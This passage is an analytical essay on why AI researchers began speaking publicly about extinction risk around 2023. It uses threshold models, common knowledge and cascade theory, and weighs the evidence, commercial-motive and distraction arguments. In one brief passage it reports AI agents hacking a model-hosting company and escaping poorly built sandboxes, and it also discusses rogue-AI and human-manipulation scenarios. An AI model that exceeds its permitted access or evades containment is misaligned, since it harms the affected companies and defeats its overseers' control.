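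Kuran's term for this is preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes the definition from his 1995 book, which is the selection of "a public preference that differs from one's private preference". The private preference is what the person would express without social pressure, for instance in a secret ballot. In Kuran's model, a person with private preference *x* chooses the public position *y* that gives the largest value of

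*V*(*y* | *x*) = *R*(*y*) + *N*(*y* | *x*).

*R* is the reputation the person gains by taking position *y*, and it grows as more people take the same side. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as *y* moves away from *x*. The formula leaves out the person's influence on the final outcome because one voice among thousands has almost none.

The same reasoning applies to a worried researcher. Suppose a researcher who talks about extinction loses 12 points of reputation if nobody else does, and one point less for every other person who speaks. Staying silent doesn't hurt their reputation, but it feels dishonest. A researcher who is willing to lose up to 12 points to be honest speaks alone. One who is willing to lose up to 7 waits until five others are speaking, since 12 − 5 = 7, and one who is willing to lose up to 2 waits for ten. All three might give the same probability of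 catastrophe in an anonymous survey.

Kuran's model doesn't fit machine learning perfectly. He assumed for simplicity that people always do better by backing one side than by staying neutral, but neutrality was easier in machine learning than in the Shah's Iran. A worried researcher could write about something else without declaring AGI harmless, which is self-silencing but hardly falsification. Researchers could also look up anonymous surveys of one another, which East Europeans before 1989 mostly could not. *Now out of Never*, an article on the revolutions of that year, argues that East Europeans "misled everyone, including themselves" by hiding their dislike of their governments, and calls the result an "aura of invincibility".

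### Two voices or forty

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. He imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot alone, one will riot if somebody else does, one needs two others, and so on up to a person who needs 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needs one other needed two instead, the first would break a window and nobody would follow. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold. Macy and Evtushenko credit Granovetter with shifting attention from people's average interest in acting to how that interest varies between them.

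Imagine a field with 100 researchers, 40 of them worried about AGI.

| Researchers | Worried? | When they speak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Yes | Always |
| 8 | Yes | Once at least five others do |
| 30 | Yes | Once at least ten others do |
| 60 | No | They have no worry to voice |

At first only two people speak. The eight won't join until more than two have spoken, and the thirty need many more than that, so the number stays at two.

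Then the eight sign a sentence together. Ten people are now speaking, and none of the eight regrets signing, because each can see nine others speaking too. The thirty see ten people speaking and join them, which makes forty. That is 20 times as many people talking about the danger as before, although nobody has changed their estimate of it.

In Granovetter's notation, if *r*(*t*) people are speaking at one moment, the number at the next is

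*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

where *F*(*r*) counts the people whose threshold is *r* or lower. Here *F*(2) = 2, *F*(10) = 40 and *F*(40) = 40. Speech can therefore settle at two or at forty, and the joint signature moves the field from one level to the other.

Only four of the eight need to start together, because each would have three co-signers and the two regular speakers, which makes five. The other four would then see six people speaking and follow. But if even one of the eight can't accept the wording and keeps quiet, only nine people speak and the thirty never start. That single refusal means 31 fewer people speaking, which is a good reason to keep the sentence short. The thirty would also stay quiet if they needed eleven others instead of ten, since only ten people would be speaking, and a survey of how worried people were would not show the difference.

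Thresholds also depend on how much a person has to lose. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to need more colleagues on strike before joining than tenured teachers would. By the same logic, most doctoral students would be among the thirty and most of the famous professors among the two or the eight.

The threshold model, unlike pluralistic ignorance, doesn't require anyone to be mistaken about what others think. All 100 researchers in this example could know that exactly 40 are worried, and still only two would speak, because the eight and the thirty are waiting for others to speak first. Chwe mentions a case of pluralistic ignorance from 1972, when 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation but 72% thought that most white people in their area did. In 2022, by contrast, language researchers' average guess of how many colleagues found an AI catastrophe plausible was almost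 exactly right. If the worried ones stayed silent anyway, thresholds could explain their silence, but pluralistic ignorance could not.

### A tally in the post

Suppose an organiser surveys the 100 researchers anonymously and mails each of them the result in a sealed envelope. They all now know that 40 are worried. Consider one of the eight, who would speak if she expected at least three of the other seven to speak with her. She doesn't know whether they received the same letter, or whether they know that she did. If they didn't receive it, they have no more reason to speak than before, and she would be speaking with only two others. Each of the seven can reason the same way about her, so the number speaking may stay at two even if all 100 read the figure.

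If the organiser announces the result at a meeting that everyone attends, she knows that the other seven heard it and that they know she heard it. This makes it possible for them to coordinate on speaking, but they still might not, because silence remains the sensible choice if each of them expects the others to stay silent. A list of signatures is stronger because the people on it are already speaking, so nobody has to guess whether they will.

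Chwe gives a real example of the private tally's weakness from American politics. In 1996, callers working for Bob Dole's presidential campaign telephoned more than 10,000 Iowa voters to attack a rival's tax plan. A spokesperson said the calls only mirrored the campaign's television commercials. But voters who got a call had little idea how many others had got one, whereas people watching a commercial know that others are watching it too. Copying people openly on an email differs from blind-copying them in the same way. A mailed tally could therefore come close to a public one if every letter listed everyone who had received it.

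### How well did the extinction statement fit the theory?

The statement met most of the conditions for bringing people to speak, but two important ones were missing.

| Condition | What happened | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People know that others have seen it | The New York Times and Deutsche Welle, among others, covered it on the day | Largely |
| Nobody has to go first in public | More than 350 names appeared together | Yes |
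| Readers can trust the names | The Center confirmed each signature | Yes |
| Few worried people would refuse the wording | 22 words and no policy | Yes |
| Readers know what a signature means | No probability, date or mechanism | No |
| Readers can see what share of the field agrees | A list of signers only | No |

The organisers collected signatures privately, so no one had to be the first to sign in public. Hinton did not have that protection when he resigned from Google alone.

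It was much less clear what a signature meant. Chwe points out that common knowledge requires shared symbols as well as a shared message, because people have to know how others understand it. Bruce Schneier signed the statement without believing that AI threatened human extinction. The AI professor who objected in Freethink had met many of the signers and thought them among the most solid scientists in the field, but he still wanted them to clarify what concerned them. Giving probabilities would have helped only a little. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed that inside an AI laboratory a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody in ordinary life would accept those odds from a plane or a drug.

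In Lewis's terms, the public event A was that Hinton and several hundred others had signed. Anyone could infer from this that they were willing to put their names beside the word "extinction". Readers learned much less about what the signatories believed, and couldn't infer how likely they thought extinction was.

A theorem by Aumann shows how much more it would take to make the beliefs themselves common knowledge. If two people start with the same probabilities, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence. Their estimates can differ if each merely knows the other's. Aumann proved this with four equally likely states of the world, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and an event that occurs in *a* and *d*. The true state is *a*.

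- The first person can tell only whether the state is one of *a* and *b* or one of *c* and *d*. Her estimate is 1/2.
- The second can tell only whether the state is *d*. He knows that it isn't, which leaves *a*, *b* and *c*, so his estimate is 1/3.

Each can work out the other's estimate, yet they disagree. The second person thinks the state might be *c*, in which case the first would not know whether the second's estimate was 1/3 or 1. So their estimates are mutual knowledge but not common knowledge.

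The signers of the extinction statement were further from agreement than this, since most had not published an estimate. Hinton and Yann LeCun are a harder case because they have disagreed in public for years. If each is sure of what the other thinks, Aumann's theorem implies that they began with different assumptions or that at least one of them has made a mistake. Aumann relayed the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information because it is unpleasant. Bengio later said he had done almost exactly that before 2023.

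The list also didn't show how many people had been asked or had declined, so readers could not tell what share of the field it represented. Later in 2023 Katja Grace's team received 2,778 answers to its survey at a response rate of 15%, so it had written to roughly 18,500 researchers. Even if all 350 original signers had been among them, they would have made up less than 2%. Granovetter allowed thresholds to be numbers or proportions, and the difference matters here. The list had more than enough names for a researcher who wanted the company of ten eminent colleagues, but far too few for one who was waiting for a tenth of the field. A student whose department had no signers might not have felt any safer.

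### Did researchers speak more easily afterwards?

If the theory is right, some researchers who were already worried in early 2023 first said so publicly after 30 May, and did so because of the list. There is little direct evidence of this. One observer sympathetic to the cause wrote in mid-2023 that the senior names on such statements were making it easier for concerned researchers to speak up, but thought that most AI researchers probably still did not see a serious, imminent danger. This was an informed impression, but the observer did not name any of these researchers or give numbers. Krueger used the past tense when he told Canadian members of parliament about the taboo on extinction, which implies that it had weakened by the time he spoke, but does not show when or why.

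The best evidence that the statement made people willing to speak would be a researcher with a dated record of private worry who went public only after its release. David Duvenaud does not fit this description. He told Vael Gates about his fears in an anonymous interview in February 2022 and later signed the statement under his own name, but he had let Gates publish the interview with his name on it before the list of signatories existed.

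The growth in signatures from more than 350 to more than 500 could reflect a cascade, in which early signatures encouraged more people to sign, or just a delay in posting names. At least one supporter complained that people who had signed were waiting for their names to appear. Without the date on which each person agreed to sign, nobody can tell which explains the growth.

The press changed its tone. The website OODA Loop, introducing a 2023 article by the journalist Will Douglas Heaven, described what had once been an extreme view of AI risk as "a mainstream talking point". But that change took place over six months, and a single statement probably doesn't explain it. Some coverage was also hostile. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* suggested in its headline that the statement might be more of the same hype. This hostility hardly matters for creating common knowledge,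 because readers who thought the warning was hype still learned who had signed it and that other readers knew too.

Audience size is a poor measure of how willing people are to speak. Fortune (2026) compared two posts by researchers who had resigned from AI companies. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and Jacob Coxon's, in September 2026, passed 100 million within days. Fortune considered the posts nearly identical except for their reach and the political climate. Both men spoke openly, so the view counts measure the public's interest rather than how hard it was to speak.

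Politicians had also begun to take an interest before the release. Roose reported that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Harris in May 2023 to discuss regulation. Altman then told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". A week before the statement, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international safety organisation. The Center for AI Safety cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. So the subject had been gaining respectability for several weeks before Rishi Sunak's quick endorsement of the statement.

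The extinction statement came 11 weeks after the release of GPT-4, with the pause letter and Hinton's resignation in between. Each of these events could have made worried people more willing to speak. GPT-4 could also have created new worry, as it did for Bengio. Isolating the statement's effect would require dated records of what many researchers believed and said before and after each event, and nobody seems to have collected them.

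Even perfect records might not give a satisfying answer, because events in a threshold model do not have separate effects that add up. If two more of the 100 researchers had started speaking in the spring, after reading about Hinton, four voices would still have been too few for the eight, so the spring would seem to have changed almost nothing. One more speaker in May would then have brought out the other 35, seemingly alone, though this would not have happened without the two from the spring. If the extinction statement did start a cascade, it may have depended on Hinton's departure in the same way.

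The example also assumes that hearing people speak does not change what anyone believes. This may be roughly true of researchers, since the median probability of an extremely bad outcome in Grace's surveys was 5% both before and after the spring of 2023. It is less likely to be true of newcomers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compared the answers 89 people gave before and after the event at Harvard in 2026. Their median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs. These people had chosen to come and were already worried, so they are a poor guide to the public. Still, some of the people who began talking about extinction in 2023 probably did so because they had been persuaded, which the threshold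 model leaves out.

Not everyone started speaking frankly. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a dinner at which the writer urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really thought. The boldest guest suggested that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including a superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map" within as little as three years. This is one anecdote from a person who campaigns for frankness, but it is what one would expect when worried people know that hundreds of scientists have signed a statement and still don't know what the person across the table thinks.

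### More voices and the same danger

The danger from AGI does not change when the number of people speaking in the example rises from two to forty. If all forty were wrong about AGI, they would still start speaking in the same order and stop at the same number. An outsider who thought only two researchers were worried learns something about opinion in the field, and she may reasonably take the danger more seriously if she trusts researchers' judgement. Someone who already knew that forty were worried has no reason to revise their estimate of the danger.

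Lewis came to regret the word "knowledge". He had analysed a kind of shared belief, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later admitted that such a belief may fall short of knowledge and may even be false.

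## Was the change driven by evidence, commercial interest or social pressure?

The number of people who spoke up in 2023 does not show that they had good reasons. Those who took the warnings at face value thought new AI systems had changed the evidence. Some critics suspected companies of advertising their products or trying to shut out rivals, and others saw a scare that grew because people kept repeating it. These explanations can all be partly true, even of the same person.

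### New evidence

ChatGPT and GPT-4 were better than most researchers had expected. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio told US senators that he, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had all revised their estimates of when AI would reach human levels of "broad cognitive competence". In Katja Grace's surveys, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022.

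But if Bengio was right about LeCun, a person could come to expect AGI sooner without becoming afraid of it. Similarly, the essay in Noema opposed making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Yet three of its four writers worked at Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded, so they had much the same evidence as he did and some of the same colleagues.

LeCun doubts that an intelligent machine would want power. In a remark quoted by Futurism, he argued that if the smartest people wanted to dominate others, scientists like Albert Einstein would have been powerful. In Time's interview *Yann LeCun*, he compared doom scenarios to the plans of James Bond villains and said there was "certainly no existential risk with current AI systems". The Einstein argument counters the idea that intelligence brings a desire for power, but not Hinton's argument that power is a useful subgoal.

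LeCun also thinks language models are a dead end. At the VivaTech fair in Paris, he said there was "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. If he is right, GPT-4 was weaker evidence about AGI than Bengio took it to be. In October 2026, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that AI would improve gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and rule humanity. He said today's AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development, according to Park Ji-eun of the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). That is a large exception, because AI research is mostly mathematics and software, and the usual argument for sudden progress is that AI will speed up AI research.

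LeCun's position has not softened. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about recent incidents of AI agents misbehaving, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes that should have contained them. Better sandboxes might well have prevented the hacking, but a machine can do exactly what people asked and still cause harm, like Norbert Wiener's imaginary war machine, which wins on points while the country is destroyed. LeCun's confidence depends on engineers building the containment properly, which they had just failed to do.

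Andrew Ng tried harder to be persuaded. In his June 2023 letter *Existential Risk?* he wrote that he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, given his respect for some of the signers, and that he would talk to people who might explain the danger. That October, in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he reported that they had told him somebody might use AI to make a bioweapon, or that AI might wipe people out inadvertently, as people have done to other species. He found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He wrote that he could not prove them wrong, but that he also could not prove that radio waves from Earth would not lead aliens here to destroy us.

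Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, went further that December and put numbers on one scenario for the next 100 years:

1. A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity. Ng gave this less than 1 chance in 1,000, because today's systems already know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm.
2. The other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it (less than 1 in 100).
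3. The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, perhaps by manipulating people into using nuclear weapons (less than 1 in 100).

Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of his assumptions debatable, but he believed the risk was "vanishingly small".

Ng's method is useful because anyone who disagrees can say which number they think is wrong. The second looks the most doubtful. If companies train their systems in similar ways on similar data, whatever made one system go rogue could affect the others too, and they would offer little protection when people needed it. The first number also depends on whether a system that can identify what people want will act on it, and safety researchers worry that it may not. Someone who chose 10%, 50% and 10% instead would get 0.5%, which is 50,000 times his figure.

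In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argued that sceptics have to be unusually sure of such numbers, because the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species, he suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. Ng gave the same figure per century rather than per flight, so the comparison is loose, but it leaves him very little room for error.

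Other sceptics relied on facts that chatbots had not changed. The Noema essay argued that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and raw materials, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only if machines ran every mine, factory and power station, but robotics was advancing much more slowly than software. One objection is that AI could manipulate people into doing the physical work. The essay proposed training people to resist such manipulation, as companies already train them to resist phishing, but this seems a weak defence against an AI much cleverer than a human scammer.

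Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term", harmless in occasional conversation but very harmful once it dominates public debate. Ng similarly told Bloomberg TV in September 2026 that the extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*).

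New evidence explains the shorter forecasts well, along with the alarm of people who already doubted that anyone could control a superior machine. But it explains alarm in general poorly, because people who expected to stay in control could see the same progress and remain calm.

### Commercial interest

Critics were calling extinction talk advertising before the extinction statement came out. In March 2023 Brian Merchant, a newspaper columnist, wrote that for someone in Sam Altman's position "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated the line on the day the statement was released. The reasoning is that a product capable of ending the world must be extremely powerful, and therefore worth buying or investing in. An essay in Undark said "Doomsaying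 is great marketing" and extended the charge to scientists who want their work to seem important. In 2026, Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* still described extinction as a story that the AI industry had imposed on everyone else.

A separate charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Suppose a government requires a licence to train large models that costs $5 million to get. A company with billions in revenue would hardly notice, but a start-up with ten employees might have to close. Developers who give their models away would have even more trouble, because they can't monitor what strangers do with the copies. Ng told the Senate forum that large companies were hyping fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them.

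LeCun made the same accusation in October 2023 and named Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. He told the scientists who had joined the warnings that they were "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research. If they succeeded, he wrote, a few companies would control AI, which he considered the real catastrophe. (The forum thread *Regulate Us!* reproduces the post.)

This charge has some basis, because Altman did favour licences for the companies that build the largest models, which is the kind of rule Ng had in mind. The executives who signed the extinction statement therefore had a possible commercial motive.

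Commercial interest explains the other signers' behavior much less well. Most of the 100 or more professors had no large model to protect from competition. Hinton gave up his post at Google, although he was ready to retire. Even Altman had voiced his worry before OpenAI existed. Scientists have interests of their own, and Ng pointed out that people who warn of catastrophe can earn speaking fees and that non-profits can raise money to fight "phantoms", but neither is a reason to want a monopoly for OpenAI.

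If fear of extinction sold AI, one would also expect more companies to use it. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. Tim Cook of Apple avoided a television interviewer's question about extinction in June 2023 and called for regulation. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement. LeCun told Forlini in 2026 that Altman and Amodei, by saying AI could kill everyone, were running "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", because it terrified the public. Five months earlier, in Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026), he had said that chief executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". Perhaps claiming that AI is this powerful can attract investors and also frighten voters, but that makes it a risky way to sell a product.

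The critics have commercial interests too. In 2023 LeCun worked for Meta, which gave its models away and would have suffered from restrictions on doing so. He now runs AMI Labs, which is building an alternative to language models. Ng's AI Fund invests in AI start-ups, and Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI developers need. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reported Huang's view that the chance of doomsday is 0% and that AI leaders who warn of it must have hidden motives. His argument depends on the 0% figure, because if a sincere person could believe in the danger, as thousands of survey answers suggest, the warnings alone are no evidence of a hidden motive.

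Ng has been more careful than Huang about questioning people's sincerity. He wrote in 2023 that he didn't doubt many worried people were sincere, and in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026) that he respected their intellectual honesty. In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025) he accused "a few enterprising entrepreneurs" of using danger to attract investors. This charge is much narrower than Huang's and more believable.

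Commercial interest probably affected which laws the executives asked for, and it may have affected how willing they were to sign. It can't explain why so many academics joined them. A warning also isn't false just because someone has a motive for giving it.

### Cascades

Social pressure can make people say what they already believe, as in the threshold model, but it can also change their beliefs. In what economists call an "information cascade", people sensibly conclude from what others say that the others must know something.

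Suppose researchers announce one after another whether they think AI is dangerous. Each starts with no opinion and privately examines one piece of evidence, which points to the right answer two times out of three.

- Ana's evidence suggests danger, so she says that AI is dangerous.
- Ben's evidence also suggests danger, and he says the same.
- Chloe's evidence suggests safety. But she can infer that Ana and Ben each found evidence of danger, so she has two pieces against one, and she says that AI is dangerous.
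- Dev's evidence suggests safety too. He realises that Chloe would have agreed with Ana and Ben whatever she had found, so he ignores her answer. That still leaves two pieces of evidence against his one, and he joins them.

Everyone after Dev is in the same position, so a hundred researchers can agree based on just two pieces of evidence, without any of them being foolish or dishonest.

The chance that Ana and Ben are both misled is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, and the chance that both are right is 4/9. If they disagree, their evidence cancels out and the next two people are in the same position as Ana and Ben were. The group therefore ends up agreeing on the wrong answer with probability

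(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5.

If 100 researchers had pooled all their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand. A cascade is still right more often than not, but it deserves far less trust than a hundred independent opinions.

The same kind of cascade could happen with a true warning, or with reassurance instead of a warning. If Ana and Ben had found evidence of safety, Chloe and Dev would have declared AI safe whatever their own evidence suggested. The calm before 2023 could therefore also have been a cascade. Such cascades are fragile, because people who know how little evidence lies behind the consensus will abandon it when something striking happens in public, such as the release of GPT-4.

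In 1999 Timur Kuran, who had written about preference falsification, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a related process, the "availability cascade". People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can call it to mind. In his Senate statement, Ng used this point against the warnings, quoting the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people asked about a tsunami in California will picture one and probably overestimate its chances. In an availability cascade, news coverage makes a danger easier to picture, so it seems more likely and more people talk about it, which leads to more coverage. Some people join in to avoid seeming ignorant or heartless.

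One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a buried chemical dump, where they thought the alarm of the late 1970s went beyond the evidence. They called people who deliberately start such a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". The Center for AI Safety arguably fits this description, since it published its statement to get people talking. But an organisation that had discovered a real danger would do the same, and Kuran and Sunstein accepted that a cascade can draw attention to a neglected problem.

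Public debate about AI has some features of an availability cascade, which spreads through imitation and needs no organiser. Hollywood has made human extinction easy to picture, and by September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the words of the extinction statement. When the warnings surged again after a viral resignation in September 2026, Ng suspected a campaign, but Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, found "imitation rather than coordination".

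The idea that repetition made extinction seem more likely fits researchers' own beliefs less well. If it had affected them, their estimates should have risen during 2023, but the median in Grace's surveys stayed at 5%. Social influence can also lower an estimate, as it did when Hinton settled on 10–20% out of respect for less worried colleagues. Averaging his published figure with theirs therefore counts the colleagues' opinions twice.

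Each side has also claimed that people who don't speak publicly agree with it. Dan Hendrycks pointed to colleagues who worried in private. Christopher Manning, a Stanford language researcher whom Ng cited in June 2023, said the field had a "large, quiet majority" who were busy building useful software and didn't share the worry. LeCun wrote that "very few" academic colleagues believed in the doomsday scenarios.

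Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who works on existential risk, largely agreed with LeCun about how many researchers were worried. In 2023 he warned his allies not to assume that everyone now agreed with them, since a majority of AI researchers probably still did not think the danger was serious and imminent. He also expected a backlash. He feared that if AI had caused no catastrophe by 2028, politicians who had spoken up would look silly and would be harder to win back just as the danger was becoming acute. His warning is somewhat more credible because it was unwelcome to his allies. Grace's results for that year fall between the rival claims, since the share of respondents who saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction was far more than "very few" but at most about half.

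Social cascades probably explain much of why extinction became a public topic so quickly. They explain much less about why particular scientists were worried, since Hinton and Bengio had each spent months thinking about the technology before there were many others to follow.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to extinction talk, whatever caused it, because it takes attention away from other problems. An essay in Noema makes this case most fully. It argues that governments can pass only so many laws a year, and that academics and funders have limited time and money. People take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a frightening topic can crowd out the rest. The essay compares AI extinction to an asteroid strike, which would be terrible but gets little money because it is so unlikely. It also argues that rules written for a future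 superintelligence could do harm now. For instance, a ban on releasing models openly might make AI companies less transparent and help a few of them dominate the market.

Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as bias and surveillance, put the objection more sharply. In June 2023 Ng quoted Emily Bender, a linguist who had written with Timnit Gebru about the dangers of language models, calling AI doomsaying a huge distraction from "discrimination, surveillance, pollution of the information ecosystem, data theft, labor exploitation". Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, worried that money and lawmakers' attention would move elsewhere. A *Nature* editorial that month urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026)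 still thought the focus on the end of the world had made AI's existing harms worse.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They divided participants into four groups. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, one read about immediate harms, one read about benefits, and one read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the items would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much those outcomes would matter.

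This is how reading about extinction changed the ratings, compared with reading nothing:

| Study (2024) | Participants | Could AI cause existential harm? (1–5) | Could AI cause immediate harm? (1–5) | Impact of immediate harms (1–10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | 3,000 in the US | +0.28 | +0.18 | Not asked |
| May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Not asked | Not asked | −0.42 |
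| June | 4,800 in the US | +0.25 | +0.12 | +0.11 |

The extinction stories made people somewhat more worried about extinction. They did not make people think AI less capable of causing immediate harm, and in February they made people think it more capable. The closest result to a distraction effect was the drop of 0.42 in May. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if AI headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the usual threshold (*P* = 0.051), and it did not reappear in the larger June study. Participants in that study generally thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

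Hoes was not trying to defend the warnings. She announced the result on social media with a reference to "sci-fi doom", which the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes with some annoyance. But the experiments do not fully answer the objection in Noema. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a senator who spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend it on facial recognition. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than months of news.

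An analysis from late 2023 looked at events outside the laboratory. Its author, who worked in AI governance, admitted to being closer to the people worried about extinction but included evidence against their side. The analysis found that Google searches for prominent AI ethics researchers had mostly held steady or risen since the spring, and that several of these researchers were gaining Twitter followers faster than before. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs.

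Two findings pointed the other way. In a rough statistical model, greater interest in existential risk was associated with slightly less interest in copyright. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers had explained that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. The author thought each strand of evidence was weak on its own. Foundations can also take longer than a few months to change their priorities.

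Official documents can also be read in more than one way. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that an American government document from 2016 and a European one from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks, whereas by 2023 von der Leyen was talking about extinction. This shows that officials added extinction to their list of risks, but not that they dropped any others. As Constantin noted, the European Union's AI Act has since put disinformation, major accidents and loss of control into a single paragraph on systemic risks.

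Warning about extinction may not even be a very good way to get attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that the public becomes more concerned about AI when it hears about jobs, relationships and mental health. That makes it less likely that fear of extinction has been drawing support away from those issues. The fear may still do harm in other ways. Ng reported that some high-school students were wary of AI because they did not want to contribute to human extinction, and LeCun said in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that a small proportion of students were depressed about it.

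Price thinks the same people should work on present and future risks together, since decisions made now will limit later choices. The Noema essay accepts some research on extinction but compares treating it as a global priority to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. Price replies that the comparison doesn't apply because worried experts give probabilities that are "very far from tiny". An afternoon that a senator spends on extinction is probably wasted if Ng's 1 in 10 million is right, even if no other cause suffers, but it is hard to call it a distraction if the median researcher's 5% is anywhere near right.

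## Did the stigma disappear after 2023?

Talking about AGI risk became much safer after 2023, though not steadily. Universities and AI companies grew more tolerant, while American politicians turned against the subject in 2024 and 2025 and came back to it in 2026. By then few people laughed at a researcher who warned of extinction, and it was more common to ask who had funded the warning.

| Setting | What a speaker risked in 2022 | In 2024–2025 | In late 2026 |
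| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universities | Doubtful referees and colleagues | Little for the famous, unclear for juniors | Much the same |
| AI companies | Harm to the employer and to one's standing there | At OpenAI, shares already earned, until May 2024 | Accusations of marketing or disloyalty |
| Politics | Laughter | The label "doomer", and the charge of helping China | Suspicion of party motives |
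| General public | Comparison with films | Mostly indifference | Scrutiny of one's friends, funders and past |

### Universities

*Science* published Norbert Wiener's warning about giving machines badly chosen goals in 1960. In May 2024 it published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors wrote that unchecked AI could end in human extinction. The paper gave doctoral students a respectable source to cite on extinction risk. That December, Hinton said in his speech at the Nobel banquet that nobody knew whether people could stay in control of machines more intelligent than themselves.

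Hinton and Bengio had little to lose by talking about AGI risk. Students get a better sign that the subject is allowed from David McAllester's deep learning course, because their own teacher begins his slides with the extinction statement.

For a while, American government funding discouraged researchers from talking about AI safety. In March 2025 Wired reported that new instructions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology to scientists who worked with the US AI Safety Institute had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them. Researchers could get round this by calling the same work security or reliability, much as an earlier generation had called it "accidents". The change also affected people who studied bias, so it was hardly aimed at AGI risk in particular.

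In the November 2026 survey, a majority favored slowing or stopping frontier development, so a worried academic no longer had reason to feel outnumbered. Nobody seems to have measured whether students who work on extinction risk get fewer interviews or grants, so the harm to their careers could be anywhere from none to considerable.

### How a contract silences people

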